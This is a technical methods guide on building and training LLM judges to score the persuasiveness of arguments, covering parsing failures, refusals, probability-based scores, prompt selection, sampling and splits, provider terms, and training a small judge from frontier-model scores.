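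Unlike persuasiveness scoring, these tasks have right answers. The closest evidence on judges comes from *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), in which small models rated the correctness of answers from 0 to 1. Restricting the output to numbers cut Gemma-2's failures from 46 to 0 out of 320 and Phi-3's from 44 to 1. But it raised TinyLlama's from 0 to 92 and Zephyr's from 0 to 112, because the permitted set left out the tokens these models normally use for numbers. A common cause of such failures is that "7" with and without a leading space are different tokens, and a list of permitted tokens may include only one. The restriction also changed the distribution of scores.

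Restricting the reply to digits also hides refusals. Suppose a judge assigns probability 0.90 to words that begin a refusal, 0.06 to "5" and 0.04 to "4". If only digits are permitted, it returns 5 or 4, and the output shows no sign of the likely refusal. The remedy is to store Z with every score and inspect the texts for which it is low. With that check in place, restriction is a sensible default for a judge that replies with one digit, once it has been compared with unrestricted replies on a few hundred arguments.

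### A naive parser and a strict one

When the judge's output is unrestricted, its replies vary more than most people expect. The table shows how two parsers handle a set of invented replies. The naive parser takes the first number in the reply and lowers anything above 9 to 9. The strict parser accepts a reply only if its last line is "Score:" and one digit, or if it contains a complete JSON object whose score is a whole number from 0 to 9.

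| Reply | Naive parser | Strict parser |
|---|---|---|
| It cites 2 studies. / Score: 7 | 2 | 7 |
| On a scale of 1 to 10, I give 7 | 1 | failure |
| 8/10 | 8 | failure |
| Between 6 and 7 | 6 | failure |
| {"reason": "It cites 2 studies, but neither | 2 | failure (cut off) |
| I can't rate this. If you are in danger, call 911. | 9 | refusal |

The naive parser returns a number every time, but only the 8 and the 6 are close to the intended score. Its worst error turns a refusal to rate the text into the highest possible score. Taking the last number instead would fix the first two rows, but it would read "8/10" as 10.

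On a scale that ends at 9, the parsing rule should not accept "8/10", because the judge was using a different scale and converting the score to 7.2 is a guess. "Between 6 and 7" could reasonably become 6.5, but the researcher must write that rule down before seeing the averages and apply it to every writer's texts. If the scale includes 10, a search for "a digit from 1 to 9, or 10" reads 10 as 1, because it stops at the first character.

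*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used a strict parser of this kind. It looked for a whole number from 1 to 10 immediately after "Score:", and counted a reply as a failure if it had no number, a number out of range, or several numbers and no clear marker. Fewer than 3% of each judge's replies failed. More than half of each judge's failures were scores given in words or replies that ended before the score. A higher limit on reply length would prevent many of those early endings.

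Failure rates depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. In Afrin and Shihab's study, Gemma-2 failed on 21% of items and Phi-3 on 14%, while five of the other six small judges never failed. Newer judges with seven to nine billion parameters never failed either, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the overall rate for the eight small judges from 4% to 11% or 2%, depending on the rewording, and one rewording raised Gemma-2's rate to 59%. The researcher therefore needs to measure the rate again after any change to the prompt, even one that looks trivial.

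### The writer's refusal, the judge's refusal and the parse failure

A missing score can have three causes, and each needs different treatment.

If the writer model refuses to produce an argument, the judge may give the refusal a valid score of 0. APE handles this with a second evaluator that checks only for refusals. Inspect Evals does the same, and reports separate shares for attempts, refusals and replies that neither refuse nor persuade. The researcher in the example should run such a check on all 100,000 texts.

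The judge may refuse to score some texts. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude, as the judge, would not score two of six safety questions for any model, whatever the answer contained. The provider's software flagged each refusal, but the original report had averaged the other four questions without mentioning the change. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. Judges tend to decline sensitive texts, so the texts they do score are not a random sample, and the average describes only those texts.

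In a parse failure, the judge rated the text but the program can't read the rating. This is the least harmful of the three, because another call usually fixes it. Code that counts refusals as parse failures reports a formatting problem that doesn't exist, as *JudgeSense* points out, and leads the researcher to fix the wrong thing.

### What failures do to an average

Suppose 20% of a writer's arguments have no readable score and the other 80% average 6.0. If the researcher drops the failures, the writer's average is 6.0. If the code stores failures as zero, the average is 0.8 × 6.0 = 4.8. Another writer whose readable scores also average 6.0, but who has only 2% failures, would get 5.9, so the two would appear to differ by more than a point only because of formatting.

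Dropping failures is better, but if the judge fails mostly on rambling, weak arguments, it raises the average of a writer that produces many of them. The true average lies between 4.8, if all the missing scores were 0, and 4.8 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6, if all were 9. On this scale the width of the range is nine times the failure rate, so at a 2% failure rate it shrinks to 0.18 points. *JudgeSense* recommends reporting such worst-case bounds when judges refuse, and warns that they are wide when refusals are common.

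Most failures should disappear on a retry. *ReGround* (2026), which used a model to judge whether passages were relevant to a reviewer's comment, retried each failed call up to a fixed number of times and then marked the item as failed. If every call failed independently with probability 0.2, two retries would leave 0.2³ = 0.8% of items without a score. The gain is smaller in practice because the same texts tend to fail again. Retrying does nothing if the judge always picks its most likely token, since it will produce the same reply. A reply that was cut off needs a higher length limit.

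Every call should record the full reply, the reason the model stopped, the attempt number, the model and prompt versions, and the parser's result. Afrin and Shihab replaced failures with a neutral 0.5, as planned, but their first run did not log which items had failed, so they had to score everything again to find out. Their conclusions were the same whether they kept the 0.5s or excluded the failed items.

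The researcher should choose the rule for handling failed replies before looking at any averages, since otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever rule gives the more interesting ranking. For the example project, a reasonable rule is to retry twice and then record a missing value, never a number. Inspect Evals made a similar change to APE, whose original code returned the words "Format error" in place of a number. If any writer still has more than 2% of scores missing, the researcher repairs the prompt and scores all ten writers again. Comparing the rates of missing scores between writers is also the best test of whether dropping failures is safe. *Inside the Unfair Judge* justified dropping them because the rate of each type of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between the groups it compared.

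### Reading the probabilities instead

A one-digit reply throws away most of the information in the judge's probabilities. The expected score keeps it:

E = Σ s · P(s) / Σ P(s),

where s runs over the allowed scores. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.2, the expected score is 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 6.5.

The most likely score is 7, and it would also be 7 for a second argument with probabilities of 0.6 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 6. The expected score separates the two, since the second argument's is 7.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that two different distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. Using the expected score also removes much of the worry about coarse scales, because ten digits can then produce any value between 0 and 9.

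The expected score is the average the researcher would get from calling the judge on the same text indefinitely, if the software samples from these probabilities unchanged. In the first example, a single sampled reply has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the average of five replies has a standard deviation of 0.8. One call that returns probabilities removes this noise and would cut the small judge's bill for 100,000 arguments from $61 to about $12. Any error in the probabilities themselves would remain.

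If the judge reasons before scoring, much of the benefit disappears. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning often makes the distribution sharper, so that the expected score and the most likely score nearly coincide. Several runs are still necessary because each score follows from one line of reasoning, and another run might produce a different digit with equal confidence.

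The program also has to read the right token. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which the reply opened with the word "Score" and the digit 3 came fourth. At the first position, "Score" had a log-probability of −0.256 (a probability of e^−0.256 = 0.77), while "3" had a probability of only 0.0006. A program that read the first position would have assigned almost no probability to a score of 3. *ReGround* first located the decision in the finished reply and treated versions of a token with and without spaces as the same. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict.

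Commercial providers that return probabilities usually return only the top few, such as the top 5 in the ChatGPT study and the top 20 in *Auditing the Judge*. If the probabilities of the visible digits add up to 0.97, the missing 0.03 can shift the expected score by at most 0.03 × 9 = 0.27 points, which is tolerable. An open-weight judge run on the researcher's own hardware gives the whole distribution, which can also be used in training.

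### Scores with more than one digit

On a scale from 0 to 10, the top score may take two tokens, "1" and "0". If the judge gives 9 and 10 equal probability, it puts 0.5 on "9" and 0.5 on "1" at the first position. A program that reads only that position computes an expected score of 5.0 instead of 9.5, so it would rate the best arguments as mediocre.

A 0–100 scale makes this worse. If the model writes one digit per token, a first "8" can be the whole score or the start of any number from 80 to 89, and the probability of 85 is P(8) × P(5 after 8). To compute the expected score, the program needs the distribution of the second token after every plausible first digit, which takes up to nine more calculations per argument, plus another for 100. Some models store every number up to 100 as a single token, which avoids the problem, but a provider that returns only the top 20 tokens will then give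 probabilities for at most 20 of the 101 scores. The researcher can check how a model splits the scores in a minute by running its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on each one.

Jin and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to score arguments with decimals such as 0.7554. They considered the results poor when the model wrote the decimals as text, so they had it write a whole number from 0 to 9 and added a small output layer, called a regression head, that turns the model's internal representation of that digit into a decimal. On the 30,000-argument collection, the correlation with human scores was 0.604 for the text version, 0.619 for a plain regression head, and 0.641 for the full method. The full method also averaged over several simulated evaluators, such as an economist and a legal scholar, so not all of the gain comes from the scale.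 The text version scored higher than the plain regression head on Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match (0.422 against 0.409). Writing out four decimals appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, and a single digit with its probabilities gives decimals without an extra layer.

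## Collecting scores to train on

In training, the small judge learns how to rate only from the 3,000 frontier-model scores. Changing the prompt after collecting them means buying them all again and repeating every training run, so it is best to settle the prompt first.

### Testing prompts

The researcher compares prompts on another 100 human-rated arguments, not on the main 400.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended text. The material included 235 persuasive essays by school students, which two or three experts had graded from 1 to 6. The simplest method put the experts' rubric into a single prompt, word for word. Another split the rubric into weighted subcriteria. A third had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, and a fourth used software to search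 for the prompt with the lowest error. The fifth, checking a list of required items one by one, did not suit essays. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale, so 0.12 is a little over half a point.

| Model | Single prompt | Subcriteria | Rewritten by a model | Optimised by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.300 |
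| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

Three administrative assistants who graded some of the essays had an error of 0.159, worse than any model with the single prompt. Prometheus 2, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters that its makers fine-tuned for general grading, had an error of 0.286. Dev and colleagues attribute this to its old base model. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to test a ready-made small judge before trusting it.

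The software optimised its prompts on synthetic essays that GPT-4.1 had written to match target scores, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts fitted those essays too closely. The project should therefore test its prompts on real arguments by the ten writers. Rewriting the prompts left the average error on the essays nearly unchanged for four of the five models and raised it for GPT-4o mini. On a set of replies to harmful requests, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436. Newer models may handle elaborate prompts better than these old ones, but the results give little reason to start with such a prompt.

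It may help to add a sentence to the judge's prompt naming what matters most for that type of question. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four answers, and adding such a sentence raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%, with the largest gain in mathematics. Showing the judge a scored example added one or two points, but nothing once they averaged eight calls.

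A set of 100 arguments is only large enough to identify bad prompts. With 235 essays, most errors in the table have a margin of about 0.016, and the three largest errors have margins of nearly 0.03. With 100 texts, the usual margin would grow to about 0.025, or 0.2 points on the 0 to 9 scale. That is small enough to reject the optimised GPT-4o prompt but too large to separate the single prompt from the rewritten one. If two prompts have similar errors, the researcher should keep the shorter one.

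### Keeping the judge the same

The researcher should request a dated version of the model, because a general name may point to a newer model next month. Even a dated version may not guarantee the same model each time. Lail and Markham warn that Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosted their OpenAI models, can switch deployments without notice, but they did not measure the effect.

To check whether the judge changes during the run, the researcher can score the same 50 arguments five times each at the start and again at the end. If repeated scores of one argument have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, chance will rarely move the average of the 50 by more than 0.16 points between rounds. A larger shift suggests that the judge has changed. Each round costs $1.68 at Fable 5.2's prices. The researcher should also score the arguments in random order, so that a change halfway through affects all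 ten writers alike, and save every raw reply, so that a new parsing rule can be applied without collecting the replies again.

### How many calls per argument

Reliability, the noise-free share of the variation in the scores, rises with the number of calls:

reliability = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_n² / k),

where σ_b is the standard deviation between arguments, σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise in one call, and k is the number of calls averaged. Suppose σ_b is 1.5 points and σ_n is 0.9. One call then gives 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.81) = 0.74, and four give 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.20) = 0.92.

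| Calls per argument | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

To find both numbers for a real judge, the researcher has it score about 200 arguments five times each. The variance of the five scores, averaged over the arguments, estimates σ_n². The variance of the 200 average scores estimates σ_b² + σ_n²/5, so subtracting σ_n²/5 leaves σ_b². High reliability only means that the judge's scores are repeatable, since the formula counts a consistent bias as a real difference between arguments.

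Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely token, does not reliably remove the noise. In Lail and Markham's test, GPT-5.4's accuracy at that setting still rose from 72.5% with one call to 77.1% with eight, which could not happen if the replies were identical.

The 15,000 calls that give 3,000 arguments five scores each could instead give 15,000 arguments one score each. For estimating an average, spreading the calls out is clearly better. With B calls in total, the variance of the average is

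(k σ_b² + σ_n²) / B,

or 3.06/B with one call per argument and 12.06/B with five. Training is not the same as averaging, but noise in single scores partly cancels there too, so one call per argument is probably the better buy for training data. Repetition matters more for arguments on which the researcher tests the small judge, because noisy scores limit the agreement that any judge can reach. The example project pays for five calls throughout because, under the plan below, every argument serves as a test case at some point.

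### Repeated calls as an alternative to training

Averaging scores from several calls to a cheap model may make the small judge unnecessary. Lail and Markham used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four answers per question. Their judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost relative to the first row |
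|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight calls | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight calls | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight calls | 82.7% | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight calls | 84.8% | 1.3 |

Calling the mini model eight times clearly beat calling the full model once, and cost slightly more. Three calls gave about 70% of the gain. Eight calls cost only five times as much as one because the estimates count the prompt once and the replies eight times.

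Part of the improvement comes from counting ties as errors. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of questions with one call and 4.5% with eight. Breaking ties at random could have recovered up to half of that 20.4%, which would raise the single call's accuracy to about 82%, level with eight calls. The true figure is probably lower, since some ties must have been between wrong answers or among more than two answers. Ties are still a problem for ranking arguments, though, and averaging removes most of them.

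Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Eight one-digit replies for each of the 100,000 arguments would cost about $95 if the provider charges for each prompt once, or $510 if each reply is a separate call. The small judge costs $61 to run on the same arguments, but the training scores, training runs and extra work add $2,330. On these figures, training pays for itself only after about 500,000 arguments at the higher API price, or nearly seven million at the lower one.

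The researcher should try a mini model on the 100 extra arguments before training anything. The gain on RewardBench 2 may not carry over, because that benchmark has correct answers and persuasiveness does not. If the mini model agrees with people about as well as the frontier judge does, the remaining reasons to train are privacy, speed and the fact that closed models get retired.

### What the providers allow

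Before buying scores, the researcher needs to know whether the provider permits training on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, but their terms differ in how far they restrict training a specialised judge.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer does not distribute them or offer them commercially to others. A judge that sorts arguments into ten levels seems to fit. Publishing its parameters so that others can repeat the work would take it outside the exception, and whether the agreement allows it would then depend on whether it competes with OpenAI's products. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, so the researcher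 should check the clause in that version before relying on it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using its services to train competing models without express approval. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits specialised classifiers and content categorisation systems, but prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models". The small judge fits both descriptions, because it is a specialised classifier with the frontier scores as its training targets. The page also requires written permission to train any model, so anyone planning to train a judge on Fable 5.2's scores should ask for that permission first.

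Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid both developing models that compete with its services and extracting or replicating any component of those services. The terms contain no exception for classifiers. It is unclear whether copying a model's ratings on one narrow task counts as replicating a component.

Using a large open-weight model as the frontier judge avoids all of these terms, although its licence may set its own conditions. Repeatedly calling a cheap closed model involves no training, so these terms don't restrict it.

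### Choosing which arguments to score

Suppose each writer has written 25 arguments for and 25 against a claim on each of 200 topics. For 150 of those topics, the researcher can take one argument per side from each of ten writers, which makes 3,000 arguments. Dev and colleagues similarly sampled their essays at random within groups defined by assignment, school grade and demographics. Including both sides matters because the small judge might otherwise learn that arguments for closing a road are strong, whatever they contain.

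Picking at random within each combination would leave few very weak or very strong arguments. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a random 3,000 would look like this:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 4 | 25 | 114 | 333 | 632 | 783 | 632 | 333 | 114 | 29 |

Two thirds of the examples score 4, 5 or 6. A judge that answered 5 every time would be off by only about 1.2 points on average, so the small judge can keep its training error low on this sample while rarely using the ends of the scale. Only four examples score 0, too few for it to learn to recognize one.

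Rough scores from the untrained Qwen3.5 9B help to find very weak and very strong arguments, and running it once over all 100,000 arguments costs about $14. From the 25 arguments in each combination, the researcher takes the one with the lowest rough score for a quarter of the combinations, the one with the highest for another quarter, and a random one for the rest. If the rough scores are reasonably accurate, this could more than double the number of arguments that score 2 or lower. The sample's average no longer estimates the average of the whole collection, so the researcher should record which of the three rules selected each argument.

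Asking a model to write bad arguments on purpose is riskier. They may be bad in ways real texts never are, and Kowal and colleagues' attempt to get persuasion at specified levels shows that a writer may not deliver them. If the project still needs such texts, the frontier judge should score them like any others.

Chen and colleagues found that longer replies succeeded more often with both people and models. If nearly all the long arguments in the training set score high, the small judge can do well by responding to length. The researcher can counter this by including pairs in which the shorter text is stronger, such as the 19-word sentence about Alder Road, which scores 6, and the 31-word Mill Lane argument, which scores 3. For the same topic and side, the researcher can take one writer's short argument with a high rough score and another writer's long argument with a low one, varying which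 writer supplies the short one. The aim is a correlation near zero between length and score across the training set. Long arguments can still score well if they contain more evidence, but the small judge then has to learn to score them on that evidence.

Sampling can't fix a bias in the frontier judge itself, such as extra points for length alone.

### Splitting by topic and writer

To choose training settings, the researcher needs to test the small judge on frontier scores that it has not trained on. Setting aside a random fifth of the 3,000 rows for this test makes the judge look better than it is, because each test argument shares its topic with about 15 training arguments and its writer with about 240. Writer models repeat themselves, so the same statistic or closing line may appear in both the training and test sets.

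The effect can be large. Suppose average scores differ between topics with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and between writers with one of 0.6. A judge that recognised only the topic and the writer, and gave each argument the score typical of the two, would correlate with the frontier scores at

√((0.8² + 0.6²) / 1.5²) = 0.67,

leaving scoring noise aside. It would look respectable without having assessed a single argument. In the bulk run, its comparison of the ten writers would merely repeat the averages of the 300 frontier scores that each writer already had.

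The researcher exposes this by keeping 30 of the 150 topics and two of the ten writers out of training, which divides the 3,000 arguments into four parts. The last column shows how well the same judge would do on each test part.

| Part | Arguments | Correlation without assessing the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 120 topics, 8 writers | 1,920 | – |
| New topics, familiar writers | 480 | 0.40 |
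| Familiar topics, new writers | 480 | 0.53 |
| New topics, new writers | 120 | 0 |

The 120 arguments in the last row give the cleanest test, but an imprecise one, since a true correlation of 0.7 could be measured as anything from about 0.60 to 0.78. The researcher can repeat the training five times, leaving out a different set of 30 topics and two writers each time. This raises the number of arguments in the cleanest test to 600 and tests every argument at least once under one of the three conditions. Once the settings are final, the researcher trains the judge on all 3,000 arguments.

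### Keeping the human ratings out

The researcher must set aside the 400 human-rated arguments and any near-copies of them before choosing the 3,000. Dev and colleagues looked for near-copies among their synthetic essays with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They discarded essays whose similarity to another exceeded 0.925, where 1 means identical. They chose this threshold by hand, and the project would have to do the same.

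The 400 are a random sample of the whole collection, so about 300 are on the 150 topics used in training and about 100 are on the other 50. The bulk run has the same mix, so the result for all 400 applies to this project. The 100 on unused topics give an early idea of how the judge would do elsewhere.

The researcher must also avoid using the human ratings to choose between versions of the small judge. Suppose ten training runs are equally good, each with a true correlation of 0.6 with people. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would appear to reach about 0.65 on the 400 test arguments by luck alone. The real inflation would be smaller because the runs share the same test arguments, but the researcher can avoid it altogether by using frontier scores to choose the run, then comparing only the chosen judge with the human ratings, once.

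## Training the small judge on the frontier judge's scores

There are three main ways to train a small judge on the 3,000 frontier scores. The researcher can attach a numerical output to a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, train the probabilities that a generative model gives to the digits, or have the model write a critique before it scores. Each method has its own loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

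### What the untrained model can do

The baseline is the same model with the same prompt and no training. The project already has its output, the rough scores from Qwen3.5 9B, so the researcher only has to correlate these with the frontier scores. The researcher should use only the half of the 3,000 arguments that were selected at random. The other half were selected for their very low or high rough scores, which inflates the correlation. If the rough scores follow a bell curve, a true correlation of 0.5 could come out as high as 0.68 on all 3,000.

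In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges, without training any of them for the job. The best result, 89.55% accuracy, came from marking answers right or wrong with the correct answer in the prompt, which no persuasion judge has. The models did much worse at open-ended scoring. When they rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, the best model's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with people's. In a test closer to what the project does, the models rated 80 conversations that two much larger models had rated with the same prompt, and the best correlation was 0.57. Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of the project's model, reached 0.45 on the summaries and 0.47 on the conversations. Phi-4 came first on the summaries but only ninth on the conversations, with 0.21, so a researcher can't choose a base model from its results on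 another kind of text.

A limited search found no published small judge trained on a frontier model's persuasiveness scores. The evidence on the three designs comes from judges that learned from people or that scored something other than persuasiveness.

### An encoder with a numerical output

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, h, instead of writing a reply. A regression output multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

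ŷ = w·h + b.

Training adjusts the weights w, the constant b and the encoder itself to minimise the mean squared error over the N examples,

(1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)²,

where y is the score to be learned.

To build a judge of persuasive style, Pauli and colleagues took short texts from news articles, clickbait, presidential debates, ChangeMyView and conversations about giving to charity. They had GPT-4, LLaMA3 or Mixtral rewrite each text to sound more persuasive in half the cases and less persuasive in the rest. Three annotators rated each of the 2,697 pairs from −3 (the rewrite is heavily more persuasive) to 3 (the original is heavily more persuasive), with no option for a tie. They trained the judge to predict the average of the three ratings. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, far above the 0.118 for the arguments about plastics, where people judged which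 argument was better rather than which used more persuasive language.

Pauli and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with about 435 million parameters, on each pair twice, once in each order, reversing the sign of the score when they swapped the order so that the model could not learn to favour a position. To score a new pair, they also ran both orders and combined the two results. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training a model on nine tenths of the pairs in each round and predicting scores for the remaining tenth. The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.388 for the difference in length alone. One round took 27 minutes on a desktop machine.

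That is close to the best possible result. If alpha roughly estimates one annotator's reliability, the average of three annotators has a reliability of 0.82, and a perfect judge would correlate with that average at about 0.91. The model also did well on sources it had not trained on, and on Mixtral's rewrites when they were excluded from training. But the task was easier than the project's, because the rewriting models were used specifically to make the two texts in each pair differ in persuasiveness.

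The model's predictions for extreme scores were too close to the mean, which is a normal effect of training with squared error. When a score is uncertain, predicting the average of the plausible scores minimizes the expected error, and that average lies nearer the middle. If a model predicts this average perfectly and its predictions correlate with the true scores at r, texts with a true score a distance D from the mean get predictions only r²D from it on average. At r = 0.845, r² is 0.71, so pairs with a true score of 3 would get about 2.1.

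Dementaviciute and colleagues later used this scorer on rewrites by fifteen mostly newer models. It was the only trained scorer among their nine tests and gave the most stable ranking, with a reliability of 0.99. Removing the effect of length hardly changed the ranking (correlation 0.93). They did not check whether people agree with the scorer on the newer models' writing.

The project needs a score for each argument, so its encoder reads one claim and one argument, and the order of the pair no longer matters. The frontier judge's scores are also less noisy. With the five calls per argument assumed earlier, their reliability is 0.93, which raises the highest possible correlation to 0.97. Pauli and colleagues' 0.845 measures agreement with people, while the same figure for the project's encoder would show only how well it copies the frontier judge, including its biases. Some of the encoder's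 agreement with the judge could come from a shared preference for long arguments, so the researcher should also compute the correlation between length alone and the judge's scores.

An encoder about twenty times smaller than Qwen3.5 9B takes very little compute to run. But it doesn't follow instructions, so it must be retrained to score a different property. Pauli and colleagues also limited the input to 256 tokens, which would truncate many of the project's arguments.

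### Training the probabilities of the digits

A generative model gives every digit a probability, and the researcher can train those probabilities directly. The ordinary loss for one example is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the correct digit. If the frontier judge gave a 3, this loss is the same whether the small judge puts the rest of its probability on 4 or on 9. The loss also can't be applied directly to an average of five scores, such as 3.4, because no single digit matches it.

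One answer is to train the model towards a bell curve around the score. For each digit d, the target probability is

q(d) = exp(−(d − y)² / 2σ²) / Z,

where σ sets the width of the curve and Z makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's probabilities,

−Σ q(d) ln p(d).

Suppose the frontier judge gave the Mill Lane argument 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, an average of 3.4. With σ = 1, the target is:

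| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.150 | 0.368 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The loss (E − y)² trains only the expected score E, so it gives the same value to very different sets of probabilities if they have the same average. The next table compares three possible outputs for the Mill Lane argument. In the last two rows, every digit not mentioned has a probability of 0.001.

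| Model's probabilities | Expected score | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | 3.4 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.62 on 0 and 0.37 on 9 | 3.4 | 0 | 6.90 |
| 0.99 on 4 | 4.0 | 0.37 | 4.61 |

A model that splits its probability between 0 (worthless) and 9 (perfect) has zero squared error if its average score matches the target. Squared error then ranks it above a model that confidently gives a 4, while cross-entropy ranks it last. Its most likely digit is 0, and a single sampled reply would almost always be 0 or 9.

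Squared error can also push a model in this direction during training. Let z(d) be the raw value that the model computes for digit d before converting the values to probabilities. The slope of the squared error with respect to z(d) is

2(E − y) · p(d) · (d − E).

When the expected score E is too low, training raises the logit of every digit above E, and it raises the logit of 9 more than that of 4 if the model gives both digits the same probability. With cross-entropy, the slope with respect to each digit's logit is p(d) − q(d), the model's probability minus the target probability, so the slopes are all zero only when the model's probabilities match the target.

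This failure does not always happen. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter judge with squared error alone, and its average correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.632 to 0.660. Adding a term for the probability of the correct score raised it to 0.679. But they started from a model that had already been trained with both terms, so its probabilities were presumably already sensible.

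At the ends of the scale, the bell curve is cut off on one side, which pulls the average of the target probabilities toward the middle. With σ = 1, the average is 0.52 for an argument with a frontier score of 0 and 8.48 for one with a score of 9. The model would therefore learn to score the weakest arguments about half a point too high and the strongest about half a point too low. With σ = 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.12.

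The project can avoid the problem because it has five scores for each argument. The target for the Mill Lane argument can be a probability of 0.6 on 3 and 0.4 on 4, which averages 3.4. This needs no special code, because training on the five replies as separate examples has the same effect under the ordinary loss. The proportions from five replies are rough, but the errors partly cancel over thousands of arguments. One pass over the 15,000 examples uses 12 million tokens, which costs $36 at the rate of $3 per million tokens for Qwen models.

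The researcher must divide the arguments into training and test sets before making reworded or rearranged copies. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on expert ratings of answers to 97 questions about Singapore's prison service. Its agreement with the experts reached an alpha of 0.58, against 0.25 for the best GPT model. But they multiplied the examples by rewording and rearranging the prompts before setting aside a tenth for testing. The model may have trained on near-copies of its test examples, so the 0.58 is probably too high.

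### A judge of conceptual reasoning

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applies the bell-curve method to a different subject. Its judge rates the quality of critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy, and was trained on scores from human experts. The results show that the method can work with little data, but they aren't evidence about persuasiveness.

The developers trained Qwen 3.6-27B with a rank-16 adapter on about 340 critiques for three epochs (passes over the data), and repeated this for five different splits into training and test sets. The model replied with one digit from 0 to 9, and they used the expected score as the rating. They measured error with a weighted version of how often the judge put two critiques in the wrong order. Training reduced this error in all five splits and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote out its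 reasoning and gave three ratings per critique. The trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one of the five divisions, the developers trained for twelve:

| Test error | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Translated into Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run did better, although it used only 262 critiques because the developers held some back for validation. The error on new critiques kept falling, even though by the end the model fitted its training ratings almost perfectly, which is often a sign of memorising.

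The project shouldn't copy the twelve epochs. Twelve epochs over 262 critiques is 3,144 training examples, counting repeats, while three epochs over the project's 3,000 arguments is already 9,000. It is safer to measure the error on held-out arguments after each epoch and stop when it no longer falls.

Most of the improvement was in scoring bad critiques, especially model-written ones. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless. The untrained judge gave 29% of them at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained judge gave none of them a score that high. Models write all the project's arguments, so it would matter a great deal if the untrained Qwen3.5 9B also overrated fluent nonsense. Training on the frontier judge's scores would not fix this if the frontier judge had the same problem.

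The developers also tested whether the judge had only learned to recognise a style. The improvement persisted when they had the critiques reworded. It was less reliable on Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions.

### Reading the score from inside the model

A model's reply may be a less accurate judgement than the model can provide by other means. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting Qwen3-1.7B's judgement on whether a response met a given criterion, using GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers as the reference.

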